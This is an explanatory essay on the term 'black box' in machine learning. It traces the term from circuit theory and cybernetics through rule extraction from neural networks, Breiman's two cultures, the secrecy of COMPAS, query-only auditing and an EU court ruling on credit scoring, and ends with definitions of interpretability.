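# Why machine learning models are called black boxes, and which ones are

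## Where the term comes from

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose predictions people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or cannot understand. A bank may keep a simple scoring formula secret, for example, while a laboratory may publish every number inside a neural network without anyone being able to explain how those numbers produce its answers. A widely cited definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin covers both cases. The phrase is older than machine learning. Electrical engineers used it neutrally for a device whose construction they did not know. By the 1990s it had become a criticism among researchers who compared neural networks with programs that could list the rules they had applied.

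### Models, features and parameters

A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and its details are learned from data. Suppose the task is to predict the monthly rent of a flat. The measured properties of each flat, such as floor area and distance from the city centre, are the features. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine how it combines the features. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions for flats with known rents come close to those rents. The algorithm is separate from the model, which makes predictions without it once training is over.

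A linear model multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_M x_M

Here y is the prediction, the x's are the features and the b's are the parameters. If b₀ is 300, each square metre adds 12, and each kilometre from the centre subtracts 20, then a flat of 50 square metres at 5 kilometres has a predicted value of 300 + 600 − 100 = 800.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. For a flat, the first question might be whether it is larger than 60 square metres. Each answer leads left or right to another question, and the last leads to a leaf, which holds the prediction for every flat that reaches it. Training chooses the questions and the values at the leaves.

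A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a function to the total. In the networks of the early 1990s, this function was usually σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer gives the prediction. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

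Anyone who has the parameters can redo the arithmetic of all three models by hand, with enough time. In the linear model, the arithmetic also explains the prediction, since every extra kilometre lowers the predicted rent by 20 whatever the size of the flat. A weight in the middle of a network can't be interpreted this way, because its effect on the prediction depends on all the units that come after it and on where each of them sits on its activation curve.

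### The sealed device

The engineering idea came from circuit theory. The Wikipedia article *Black box* traces it to network synthesis, which Wilhelm Cauer published in its most developed form in 1941. The designer starts from the transfer function, the desired relation between the input and output signals, and then looks for a circuit that has it. Only the circuit's response matters to the rest of the system, so the designer can treat the circuit as a closed box with terminals. Cauer did not use the phrase "black box". Vitold Belevitch dated the idea earlier, crediting Franz Breisig with explicitly using two-port networks (circuits with one pair of terminals for input and another for output) as black boxes in 1921. The modern meaning seems to have entered English around 1945. An encyclopedia article is weak evidence of who came first, and these dates are probably best treated as approximate.

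Elizabeth Petrick's *Building the Black Box* (2020) recounts how cyberneticians in the 1950s and 1960s took up a concept that electronic engineers had already described. The cyberneticians came from many sciences and studied control and communication in animals and machines. They used the black box as a metaphor, a physical model and a mathematical model, and Petrick finds that their understandings of it differed as much as their scientific aims did.

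Ross Ashby discussed the concept fully in 1956. He began with an engineer who has to work out what he can about the contents of a sealed box by applying any voltage to its input terminals and watching its output terminals. The problem had actually arisen when a secret bombsight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. A doctor testing the speech of a patient with brain damage faces much the same problem, as does a child finding out which movement of a handle releases a latch.

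Such an investigator can collect only a record of inputs and outputs in order of time, and must draw every conclusion from rearranging it. If a given state and a given input always lead to the same next state, the investigator can draw up a table that predicts the box's behaviour completely, but the table does not show how the box is wired. A circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on may have its two contacts in series, or any of an unlimited number of other arrangements with the same behaviour. The investigator may not even be able to tell whether the box is mechanical or electrical. A heavy wheel turned through a spring and slowed by a liquid can give the same output for every input as a circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If the middle of each is covered, no test at the terminals can tell them apart.

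That limit holds for machine learning models too. Researchers now say a person has black-box access to a model if they can only submit inputs and see outputs, and white-box access if they also have its parameters and internal values. Black-box access can show what a model does on the inputs tried, but many different mechanisms would produce the same outputs.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, wrote the definitions closest to modern usage. They appear in a footnote to the preface he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961. He defined a black box as an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, although we may have no information about the structure that performs it. A white box is a similar apparatus whose builders put in the relation between input and output according to a definite plan. Wiener called both terms "convenient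 and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage".

He needed the pair for a procedure. The black box in his preface is a nonlinear circuit that nobody has yet analysed, and the aim is to build something that behaves like it. Wiener feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of white boxes, and looks for the mixture of white boxes whose combined output matches. Write B for the output of the black box and W₁, W₂ and so on for the outputs of the white boxes, and suppose that

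B = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + c₃W₃ + …

The unknowns are the coefficients c. Wiener picks white boxes whose outputs are orthonormal under the noise, meaning that the product of two different outputs averages to 0 and the square of each output averages to 1. Multiplying both sides of the equation by W₁ and averaging removes every term on the right except the first, so the average of B × W₁ is c₁. The other coefficients follow in the same way. With feedback, the white boxes can adjust themselves to the right levels. The assembly is then operationally equivalent to the black box, though its internal structure may be vastly different.

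Wiener described such procedures as a process of "working in, or learning". Machine learning likewise fits an adjustable system to the observed behaviour of an unknown one, but today the fitted system is the one called a black box. In Wiener's usage, the black box was the unknown system under study, and the fitted system was white because its builder had designed every part of it. Nobody in this literature was complaining when they called a box black, since an investigation normally began with a system whose workings were unknown.

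### Neural networks beside expert systems

It is unclear who first called a machine learning model a black box. By the mid-1990s, researchers were using the term for neural networks as if readers already knew it. Their complaint came against the background of an older kind of artificial intelligence.

An expert system stored its knowledge as if–then rules, which engineers had drawn from long interviews with human specialists. A separate part of the program, the inference mechanism, chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. When a user asked how MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, had reached a conclusion, it could display the rules it had used. This kind of explanation accurately records the steps that led to the answer, in terms that a doctor already uses. It doesn't explain why the rules are true, however, and a chain of fifty rules can be tedious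 to follow.

Neural networks trained on examples needed no interviews, and on many tasks they predicted better than their rivals. In the survey *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Richard Baron (1994) wrote that the main drawback of neural networks in real applications is that they appear as black boxes, with no explanation of how a given output relates to a given input.

Baron's survey also shows that people had been looking inside neural networks for years, with some success. When David Rumelhart and colleagues introduced the backpropagation method of training in the 1980s, one of their test cases was a network that learned who was related to whom in two families, one English and one Italian, with the same family tree. They studied the weights leading into the first hidden layer and found that one unit marked nationality, another the generation, and another the branch of the family.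 Baron objected that each such finding applied only to its own problem, so an engineer with a different network had to start again. He wanted a general method whose output looked like the rules of an expert system.

Stephen Gallant had built one of the early attempts, a diagnostic network whose units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments. Each unit was true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). To justify a conclusion, the program listed the inputs that supported it, from the largest weight to the smallest, and added them to a rule one by one until their total weight exceeded that of all the unit's other inputs. Suppose four inputs support a conclusion, with weights of 6, 4, 3 and 2. The first input's weight of 6 is less than the other three's total of 9, so the program adds the second. The rule can then stop at two conditions, with a total of 10 against 5, because the remaining two inputs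 could not reverse the result even if both changed sides. Doctors judged the resulting rules reasonable. According to Baron, though, many of the rules that could be extracted were irrelevant, and Gallant saw the system as an aid to the engineers who wrote expert systems, not a replacement for them.

Gallant's units had meanings from the start because he assigned one to each. The same is true, with a complication, of the method Towell and Shavlik proposed in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991). They wrote that finding out why a trained network makes a particular decision is "all but impossible". They argued that it is hard to trust a network whose decisions cannot be explained, and hard to apply what it has learned to a related problem. Their solution was to translate a set of rough rules from specialists into a network with a unit for each rule, train that network on examples,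 and then turn the trained network back into rules.

The last stage relies on the observation that individual links into a unit seldom matter by themselves and many are interchangeable. The program groups links of similar weight, gives each link its group's average weight, drops the groups that never affect whether the unit becomes active, adjusts the biases again, and writes what remains as rules. In the worked example, seven links lead into a unit that becomes active when their total exceeds 10.9. The links from inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6.1, and the other four have weights of about 1.1. Any two of the heavy links total about 12.2, which is enough to activate the unit, but one heavy link and all four light ones total only about 10.5. The program can therefore drop the light links and replace the seven weights and the threshold with a single rule: the unit is active if at least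 two of A, C and F are true.

Towell and Shavlik tested this on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA that mark where the copying of a gene begins. The specialists' initial rules had sorted only half the promoter examples correctly. The extracted rules were at least as accurate as the networks on examples held back from training, and Towell and Shavlik suspected that simplifying the networks had removed some of their fit to chance patterns in the training data. They admitted that the promoter rules were somewhat murky, but thought them far easier to understand than the 3000 links they came from. The method relied on units keeping roughly the meaning that the initial rules had given them, so it did not work on networks that started from random weights, as most do.

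Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) describes a way to extract rules from ordinary networks. In a distributed representation, single hidden units do not stand for anything a person could name, so translating the network unit by unit gives nonsense. Thrun instead checks candidate rules against the network as a whole. A candidate has the form "if every input lies within these ranges, the answer is class C". To test it, his program assumes that some input within the ranges gives an answer outside C. It then works out, layer by layer and in both directions, which values each unit could take under that assumption. If no possible values remain, the assumption is contradictory and the rule is proven for that network, with no sampling and no approximation.

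He tried it on a network that told safe positions of a robot arm from positions in which the arm would hit the table. Some of the rules were pleasingly broad. One needed only upper limits on two joint angles, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. Further rules brought less and less:

| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
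| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The network behind these numbers had five hidden units. With fully connected layers, that makes about fifty weights and biases, yet ten thousand rules did not describe it completely. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, while each rule describes a box with straight sides, and no finite number of such boxes fills a curved region exactly. Thrun doubted that any technique would ever translate arbitrary networks accurately into compact sets of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". His result also counts against the assumption that a model is opaque because it is large. This network was tiny, and the translation failed because it had to be written as rules.

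Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, were more hopeful, and they also spelled out what the label meant. They wrote that networks are often regarded as black boxes, meaning that "their predictions are not as interpretable as those of decision trees". By this definition, a network is a black box because something else is clearer. They attributed the problem to the lack of a proper technique. They reported that the rules their algorithm extracted from networks came close to those of decision trees in accuracy, in number and in conditions per rule, and kept the high accuracy of the original networks. If they were right, the opacity was temporary and due to the available tools, though Thrun's robot arm suggests that it also depends a good deal on the problem.

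By the same year, there was enough of this work for Andrews and colleagues to publish a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Its references trace back through Gallant to studies of explanation in expert systems and to a 1977 paper on production rules, the if–then rules that earlier programs used. Rule extraction took its idea of a good explanation from that earlier research.

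### Trepan, and a different scale of colours

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik took a different approach with Trepan, a program they published in 1996. It submits inputs to the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that imitates them, without reading the network's weights. Trepan extended an earlier method of theirs, based on sampling and queries, that Thrun had already mentioned.

The program starts with the inputs from the training data and replaces the recorded answers with the network's own, including its mistakes. It then picks the question that best separates inputs for which the network gives different answers. The question may take the form Towell and Shavlik had used, "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which keeps the tree smaller. Each answer leads to a new branch, where the program picks another question.

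Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data on the lower branches, because every split divides the examples. When too few examples reach a branch, Trepan generates new ones that resemble the training data and satisfy every condition on the path to that branch. It can use these because the network will label any input. For each unfinished branch, Trepan multiplies the share of inputs that reach it by the rate at which the tree disagrees with the network on them, then extends the branch with the largest product. A branch stops growing when the network gives almost the same answer to everything on it, and the whole tree stops growing when it reaches the size the user has set.

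The measure of success is fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the tree and the network give the same output. If they agree on 930 of 1,000, fidelity is 93%. Unlike accuracy, fidelity counts it as a success when the tree repeats the network's error and as a failure when the tree is right but the network is wrong. This is appropriate if the purpose is to describe the network.

Trepan needs only black-box access, so it would work on any model that classifies inputs. It has the same limit that applied to the sealed device. A tree with perfect fidelity would reproduce what the network does without showing how the network does it, just as the spring and the wheel don't show whether there is a coil behind the cover.

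Control engineers were meanwhile using the same term for some of the same models, but with a different meaning. System identification is the branch of their field that builds mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements. A 1995 overview by Jonas Sjöberg and colleagues sorts these models by how much prior knowledge of the physics goes into them. For a white-box model, the engineer knows the physics completely and derives the whole model from it. For a grey-box model, the engineer uses physical insight to choose the model's form and estimates some of the numbers from measurements. For example, an engineer modelling a heated tank may know how heat balances but have to estimate how fast the walls lose it. A black-box model uses no physical insight. The engineer takes a flexible family of functions that has worked well before and fits it to the data.

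On this scale, a model's colour depends on where it came from, not on how easily a person can follow it. A linear equation with three fitted coefficients and no physics behind it is a black box, whereas a simulation built entirely from known laws is white, even if it has too many equations for anyone to trace a result through them. Setiono and Liu's comparison of neural networks with decision trees would have a different result on this scale, because a tree fitted to data without physical knowledge is as black as a network. Neural networks are black in both senses, for unrelated reasons, so readers can easily mistake one field's meaning for the other's.

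### Breiman's two boxes

Both meanings appear in *Statistical Modeling*, an influential article by the statistician Leo Breiman (2001). Breiman asked readers to think of data as coming out of a black box. Input variables x go in one side, responses y come out the other, and inside, "nature functions to associate" the two. This is still the engineers' meaning of the term, with the world as the unknown system.

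Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the unknown inside of the box. Members of the data modelling culture assume that nature works in a particular way, such as by a linear equation with some random noise, then estimate the coefficients and read them as facts about the world. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture leave the inside of the box unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well. Breiman listed both decision trees and neural nets as examples of their tools. He put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture, but Bradley Efron, in a comment printed with the article, said the algorithmic culture was a good deal larger than 2%, at least around Stanford.

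That pairing seems odd after reading Setiono and Liu, who had used the tree as the standard of clarity and called the network black by comparison. Breiman grouped methods by whether the analyst claims to know how nature produced the data, and someone who fits a tree makes no such claim. When Breiman once described the tree method to a prominent colleague, the colleague's first question was "What's the model for the data?", but the method didn't have one.

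Later in the article, Breiman said that trees are easier for people to understand than the more complex methods. "On interpretability, trees rate an A+", he wrote. He had once grown a large tree to find the causes of delay in criminal trials, and explained it to the assembled judges of Colorado. One of the tree's questions separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those people in District N were dragging their feet. The judges could read the model without help and compare it with what they knew.

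He gave trees only a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, earned an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because working out how a hundred trees had arrived at a majority was a "Herculean task". Breiman then extended the term "black box" from nature to the models. He wrote that nature forms its outputs in a black box and that the most accurate prediction methods, including neural nets, forests and support vector machines, "are also complex black boxes". "So we are facing two black boxes", he wrote, and ours seemed to him only slightly less inscrutable than nature's. This second list does not include the single tree. In this usage, a model is a black box because nobody can follow how it works, including the people who built it.

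Breiman did not regard this as a defeat. To find out which variables a forest relied on, he scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the errors increased, much as an engineer would test a sealed device by disturbing an input and watching the output. The statisticians who commented on the article used the term in both senses. David Cox contrasted a "directly empirical black-box approach" with one that takes account of an underlying explanatory process, which is close to the control engineers' sense. Efron applied the term to the new algorithms with their "enormous numbers of adjustable parameters", sometimes more than there are data points. He added that the whole point of science is to open up black boxes.

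People who mean different things by "interpretable" can still sort the same model differently. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020), a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, concluded that Breiman's two cultures were really an interpretable and an uninterpretable style of modelling. He called regression interpretable, and deep learning, forests and trees uninterpretable, although Breiman had given trees his highest mark for interpretability. Pearl argued that a regression can potentially be read as a statement about causes in the world, whereas a tree describes only the analyst's way of predicting, so by his test even the tree that the judges in Colorado followed branch by branch was uninterpretable.

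## Secret models and models too complex to follow

The phrase "black box" is confusing because it covers both models that their owners keep secret and models that anyone may inspect but nobody can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either "a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend" or a proprietary function, though some models are both.

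*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) makes nearly the same point from the observer's perspective. It describes the internals of a black box as either unknown to the observer or "known but uninterpretable by humans". Its examples include neural networks, ensembles of classifiers, and mixtures of data mining, legacy software and hard-coded expert systems. Expert systems were the transparent alternative in the 1990s, but if a bank's programmers wrote the rules decades ago and nobody has kept the documentation, an observer may know as little about those rules as about any neural network.

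Rudin's word "proprietary" is about who owns a model, whereas "unknown to the observer" is about who knows how it works. A firm's secret formula is a black box to the people it scores but familiar to the engineer who wrote it. When the obstacle is complexity, both definitions refer to humans in general, without distinguishing between people who understand more or less. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes, however, that what counts as a black box also varies with the observer's sophistication.

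In 2016, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Rudin's definition leaves out technical illiteracy. Suppose a lender publishes a formula with five coefficients and an exponential function. Any statistician can follow it, but many of the lender's customers can't. Someone with the right training could explain it to them in an afternoon. They couldn't do the same for a secret formula unless somebody disclosed it, or for a model too large for even a trained person to follow.

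### Four cases

Secrecy and complexity are independent of each other, so there are four combinations:

| | People could follow the working | Nobody can follow the working |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps it secret | COMPAS, a US score for the risk of re-arrest (probably) | A language model available only through an interface |
| Anyone can inspect it | A published medical scoring system | A language model with downloadable weights |

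A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If its developer releases the weights, anyone can store them and repeat every calculation, and still be unable to explain how those calculations lead to a particular answer. An article in The Conversation calls an AI system a "glass box" if its algorithms, training data and model are all open to view, but adds that researchers sometimes call aspects of even these systems black boxes.

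When the developer offers the model only through an interface, customers type in text and receive text back, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer's staff can inspect those weights as freely as anyone can inspect a downloaded model. The model therefore belongs in the top row of the table for customers and in the bottom row for staff.

Medical scoring systems are easy to follow. According to Rudin, physicians have developed hundreds of them. Each is a short linear model with whole-number coefficients, so a doctor can calculate the score by adding up points. For example, a system might give one point for an age above 65, one for confusion and two for very low blood pressure. If a patient scores three, the doctor can see which findings produced that total.

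### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) predicts whether a person will be arrested again after release. Courts across the United States use it in parole and bail decisions. Its formula is a trade secret and takes more than 130 inputs, which people type in from a survey.

COMPAS is probably the best-known example in the literature on black box machine learning, yet Rudin points out that it is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it using carefully constructed surveys and their own knowledge, without any standard learning algorithm. She adds that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Yet elsewhere her article treats COMPAS as an example of an "overly complicated" black box. The two descriptions are compatible if the complaint is about length, since adding up 130 answers is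 tedious but a patient person can follow every step. The evidence that COMPAS is simple comes from documents and studies of its scores, and nobody outside the company can settle the question without the formula. Doboszewski and Elder adopt Rudin's classification in 2026, so they don't provide independent support for it.

The survey's length also causes harmful errors. Rudin calculates that if typists get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. With exactly 130 entries and independent mistakes, the chance of an error-free survey is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so nearly three in four would contain at least one error. Some of these errors have determined bail decisions. The length doesn't seem to add much accuracy, since a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

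Secrecy can also lead people to misread a model's score. The COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. Because the formula is secret, judges can't check whether it includes the current charge. They may assume that it does and give the charge too little weight.

The dispute over whether COMPAS depends on race shows how hard it is to work out a secret formula from its results. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Their model depended on race even after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin, citing criminologists who had criticised the analysis, replied that this conclusion doesn't follow.

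A small invented case makes the objection concrete. Suppose a secret score gives 4 points to anyone with at least one prior arrest and 0 to everyone else. It does not use race at all. In the available records, half the people in group A have no prior arrests and half have two, while everyone in group B has exactly one. An outsider who fits a linear model with a term for group membership gets

score = 2 × (number of prior arrests) + 2 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

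For group A this gives 0 and 4, and for group B it gives 2 + 2 = 4. Every value matches the secret score, so the formula has a fidelity of 100% on these records. But it adds two points for belonging to group B, which the secret score never does. The extra term is there only because a straight line can't represent a score that jumps at the first arrest and then stays level.

For a person in group B with no prior arrests, the secret formula would give a score of 0 and the linear one would give 2. No such person appears in the records, so an investigator who has only past scores can't discover the difference, though one who could submit an invented case would find it immediately.

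Rudin's objection has this form, though real records are messier. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She calls this "entirely possible", and no one can say more than that while the formula stays secret. Even if it is true, it would not show that the scores are fair, because a score that never uses race can still be higher on average for one group if its inputs differ between groups.

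### What secrecy protects

Outsiders know which variables a complicated but open model uses and what mathematical form it has, and they can analyse its parts. They may have none of this information about a simple secret model, and may not even be allowed to submit inputs to it.

An owner has good reason to refuse that permission. Suppose a company keeps the earlier rent formula secret (300 plus 12 for each square metre minus 20 for each kilometre from the centre) but answers queries. A rival who guesses that the model is linear asks about a flat of 0 square metres at 0 kilometres and gets 300. Changing only the area to 1 square metre gives 312, and changing only the distance to 1 kilometre gives 280. These three answers reveal the whole formula. A linear score with 130 inputs would take 131 queries. The calculation is harder if the company rounds its answers or gives only a yes or a no, but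 a short formula is still easy to copy. Rudin concludes that companies have an incentive to make proprietary models complicated, because complexity helps to keep them secret.

She also objects that the company that profits from a secret model doesn't necessarily suffer from its errors. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality predictions from a proprietary machine learning model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people found their cars covered in ash. According to Rudin, the US Environmental Protection Agency's free and thoroughly tested air quality index would have given a reliable result, whereas outsiders will never find out what went wrong with BreezoMeter's model. In another of her examples, John Zech and colleagues found that their own neural network for chest X-rays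 was responding to the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. They couldn't follow the network in full either, but they could investigate the problem because they had access to the network and its images.

The usual defence of secrecy is that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that a model people can game is usually badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, someone who improves their score should have become more creditworthy. That seems right for inputs that affect the outcome, such as the size of a person's debts, but it is less convincing for inputs that are only signs of the outcome. If a fraud detector relies on the time of day at which criminals tend to act, criminals who know this can evade it by acting at another time.

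### Black-box access

In the third usage, "black box" describes an investigator's access to a model. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, notes that researchers often call neural networks black boxes because nobody completely understands their internal operations, but it defines a black box as a model to which "we only have oracle (query) access". A buyer considering a trained model on an online marketplace might have only this access, as might an auditor checking whether another company's model complies with the rules.

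A method of this kind ignores the model's internals even when they are available. Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE to explain single decisions of a black box while "disregarding its internals", and they assume nothing about how the black box was made. Suppose a model has refused a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old who has no job and no car. LORE generates many variations on this applicant with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best ones. Half of the search looks for similar applicants whom the model would also refuse, and half for similar applicants whom it would accept. LORE then grows a decision tree on both groups and finds the branch that contains the real applicant. In this example, that branch refuses applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. LORE also looks for branches with the opposite answer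 that the applicant could reach by changing as few conditions as possible, such as one that grants the loan to a clerk with a car.

LORE would follow the same steps if the model behind the interface were a decision tree that the bank had published. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which Guidotti also led, reports that the developers of LIME, a related method, tested it on decision trees and logistic regressions as if these were black boxes. Because people can read these models, testers can check the explanation against the features the model actually used. Scientists may also ignore a model's internals because the details don't matter for their purpose. Helen Meskhidze, whose work on cosmology Doboszewski and Elder discuss, distinguishes this deliberate black-boxing from opacity in the model itself.

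Investigators differ in how freely they can query a model and in how much detail they get back. LORE's designers assume that an investigator can query the model as often as necessary, and they say that this is certainly so in a legal argument in court. Researchers outside the company behind COMPAS, however, cannot query it that freely. In the published version of their survey, Guidotti et al. (2018) ask whether the investigator may submit new inputs at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, but they leave the question aside because the literature had generally not addressed it. If an interface replies "refused, 51%" instead of just "refused", an investigator can tell that the case was close. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* notes that an investigator can also use these fuller answers to train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation.

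Auditors who can only submit queries can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a lending model refuses everyone with a certain combination of features, and one random application in 100,000 has that combination. An auditor who submits 10,000 random applications has about a 90% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of never triggering the refusal. If the model is a list of rules, an auditor with white-box access can read the rule that causes the refusal.

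A neural network has no such line to read, but access to its parameters still saves an auditor a lot of work. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An auditor who can only query the model has to submit the original image and 150,528 altered copies to find out how a tiny change in each number affects the output. With the parameters, the auditor can get all of these effects in a single pass, using the same calculation that traces errors back through the network during training. The auditor can then look for the small changes to the image that are most likely to reverse the answer.

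An auditor with query access must also trust the owner to connect them to the same model that customers use. The auditor could not detect a substitution from the answers without comparing them with answers that customers had received.

### Are neural networks white boxes?

If a black box is a model that an investigator can only query, a neural network is not a black box to its developers. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that neural networks are white boxes because developers can read and change every parameter. Steven Byrnes replied that reading the parameters is not the same as understanding them.

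Anyone who has a model's weights can read and change every parameter, but a customer who reaches the model through an interface cannot. Developers with this access can alter a network's behaviour without knowing what any weight stands for. During training, a program calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. If raising a weight by 0.01 would increase the error by 0.003, the program lowers that weight a little, and it adjusts each of the other weights by the same method.

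Developers with access to the weights still don't know how the network will respond to an input unlike those they have tested. For that they would need to know what the weights compute, and here Byrnes's reply applies. Reading the weights has sometimes led to understanding, as it did for Rumelhart and colleagues with their small family-tree network, but that took further investigation after the weights were available. Anyone who argues that a network is predictable because it is a "white box" is therefore using the term in two senses, first for access to the weights and then for understanding what they compute.

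Developers who have access to a network can change it and measure the result, even if they don't understand it. So it can be the same mistake to argue, in the opposite direction, that nobody can control large networks because nobody understands them. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio tells a Canadian parliamentary committee that such a system is "not really a black box", since it is very easy to look into. He said people know which objective the training optimised, which tells them a lot about what the system is trying to achieve, and they can measure how many errors it makes on average on new cases. The difficulty, he continued, is that these systems are very complex, and that humans designed how they learn but not the details of what they learn.

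A good average over test cases doesn't rule out errors on rare inputs, though. The lending model that wrongly refuses one applicant in 100,000 would have an excellent average.

Wiener called a box white only if its builders had planned the relation between its input and its output. The developers of a neural network plan its layers and its training, but the relation between input and output comes from the data. By that definition, a trained network isn't a white box, even if its developers can read every weight.

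### A credit score before the EU's highest court

A court can order an owner to disclose a secret, but not to explain how a model works when nobody knows. European law has mostly treated black boxes as a problem of secrecy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether a company's explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

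*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case, C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused because she had not passed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had infringed the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved in the check, or at least by not sufficiently explaining why it could not.

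CK then tried to have that decision enforced, which led to a second dispute, this time with the city administration of Vienna. The Austrian court handling it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was the result. In its summary of the ruling of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice states that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". This is meant to let people understand which of their personal data the company has used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A company that believes the information contains a trade secret can't simply refuse to provide it. It has to tell an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

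The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the duty as explaining the procedure and principles instead. That is sensible if the aim is for customers to understand the decision, since many of them could not read the algorithm. In Burrell's terms, the remedy addresses technical illiteracy as well as secrecy.

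The word "actually" may matter more than the rules on trade secrets. If courts read it strictly, a company could not satisfy the duty with an approximation that reproduces its scores, like the invented formula that added two points for group B, because the company never applied that formula to anyone. A lender that uses a points table could easily describe what it applies, but one that uses a large neural network could give a judge every weight in a closed hearing and still be unable to describe the principles, because its own engineers can't describe them either.

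## What it means to understand a model

Researchers disagree about what engineers still don't know about a network when they can read every weight. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three things it might mean. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people know how it will behave, for instance because they can prove that it always settles on one solution.

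### A network with two inputs

These standards are easiest to compare on a model small enough to write out in full. Take a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and suppose the light is on exactly when one of them is up. This network computes whether it is on:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

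y = h₁ − 2h₂

Here max(0, z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many newer networks use this function in place of the σ curve. The four possible inputs give:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A decision tree with four leaves gives the same answers:

```
Is x1 = 0?
├─ yes: is x2 = 0?
│       ├─ yes: 0
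│       └─ no:  1
└─ no:  is x2 = 0?
        ├─ yes: 1
        └─ no:  0
```

Both models are simulatable, since the tree takes two questions and the network takes a few lines of arithmetic. The tree is also decomposable, because each question is about the position of one switch. The network is decomposable too, but its parts are harder to interpret. h₁ is the number of switches that are up, h₂ is 1 only if both are up, and the weight of −2 cancels the count of 2 in that case.

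A part can have a clear meaning and still explain little by itself. Knowing the answer to the tree's first question is no help in guessing whether the light is on. Lipton gave a similar warning about linear models, whose weights look easy to read. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine.

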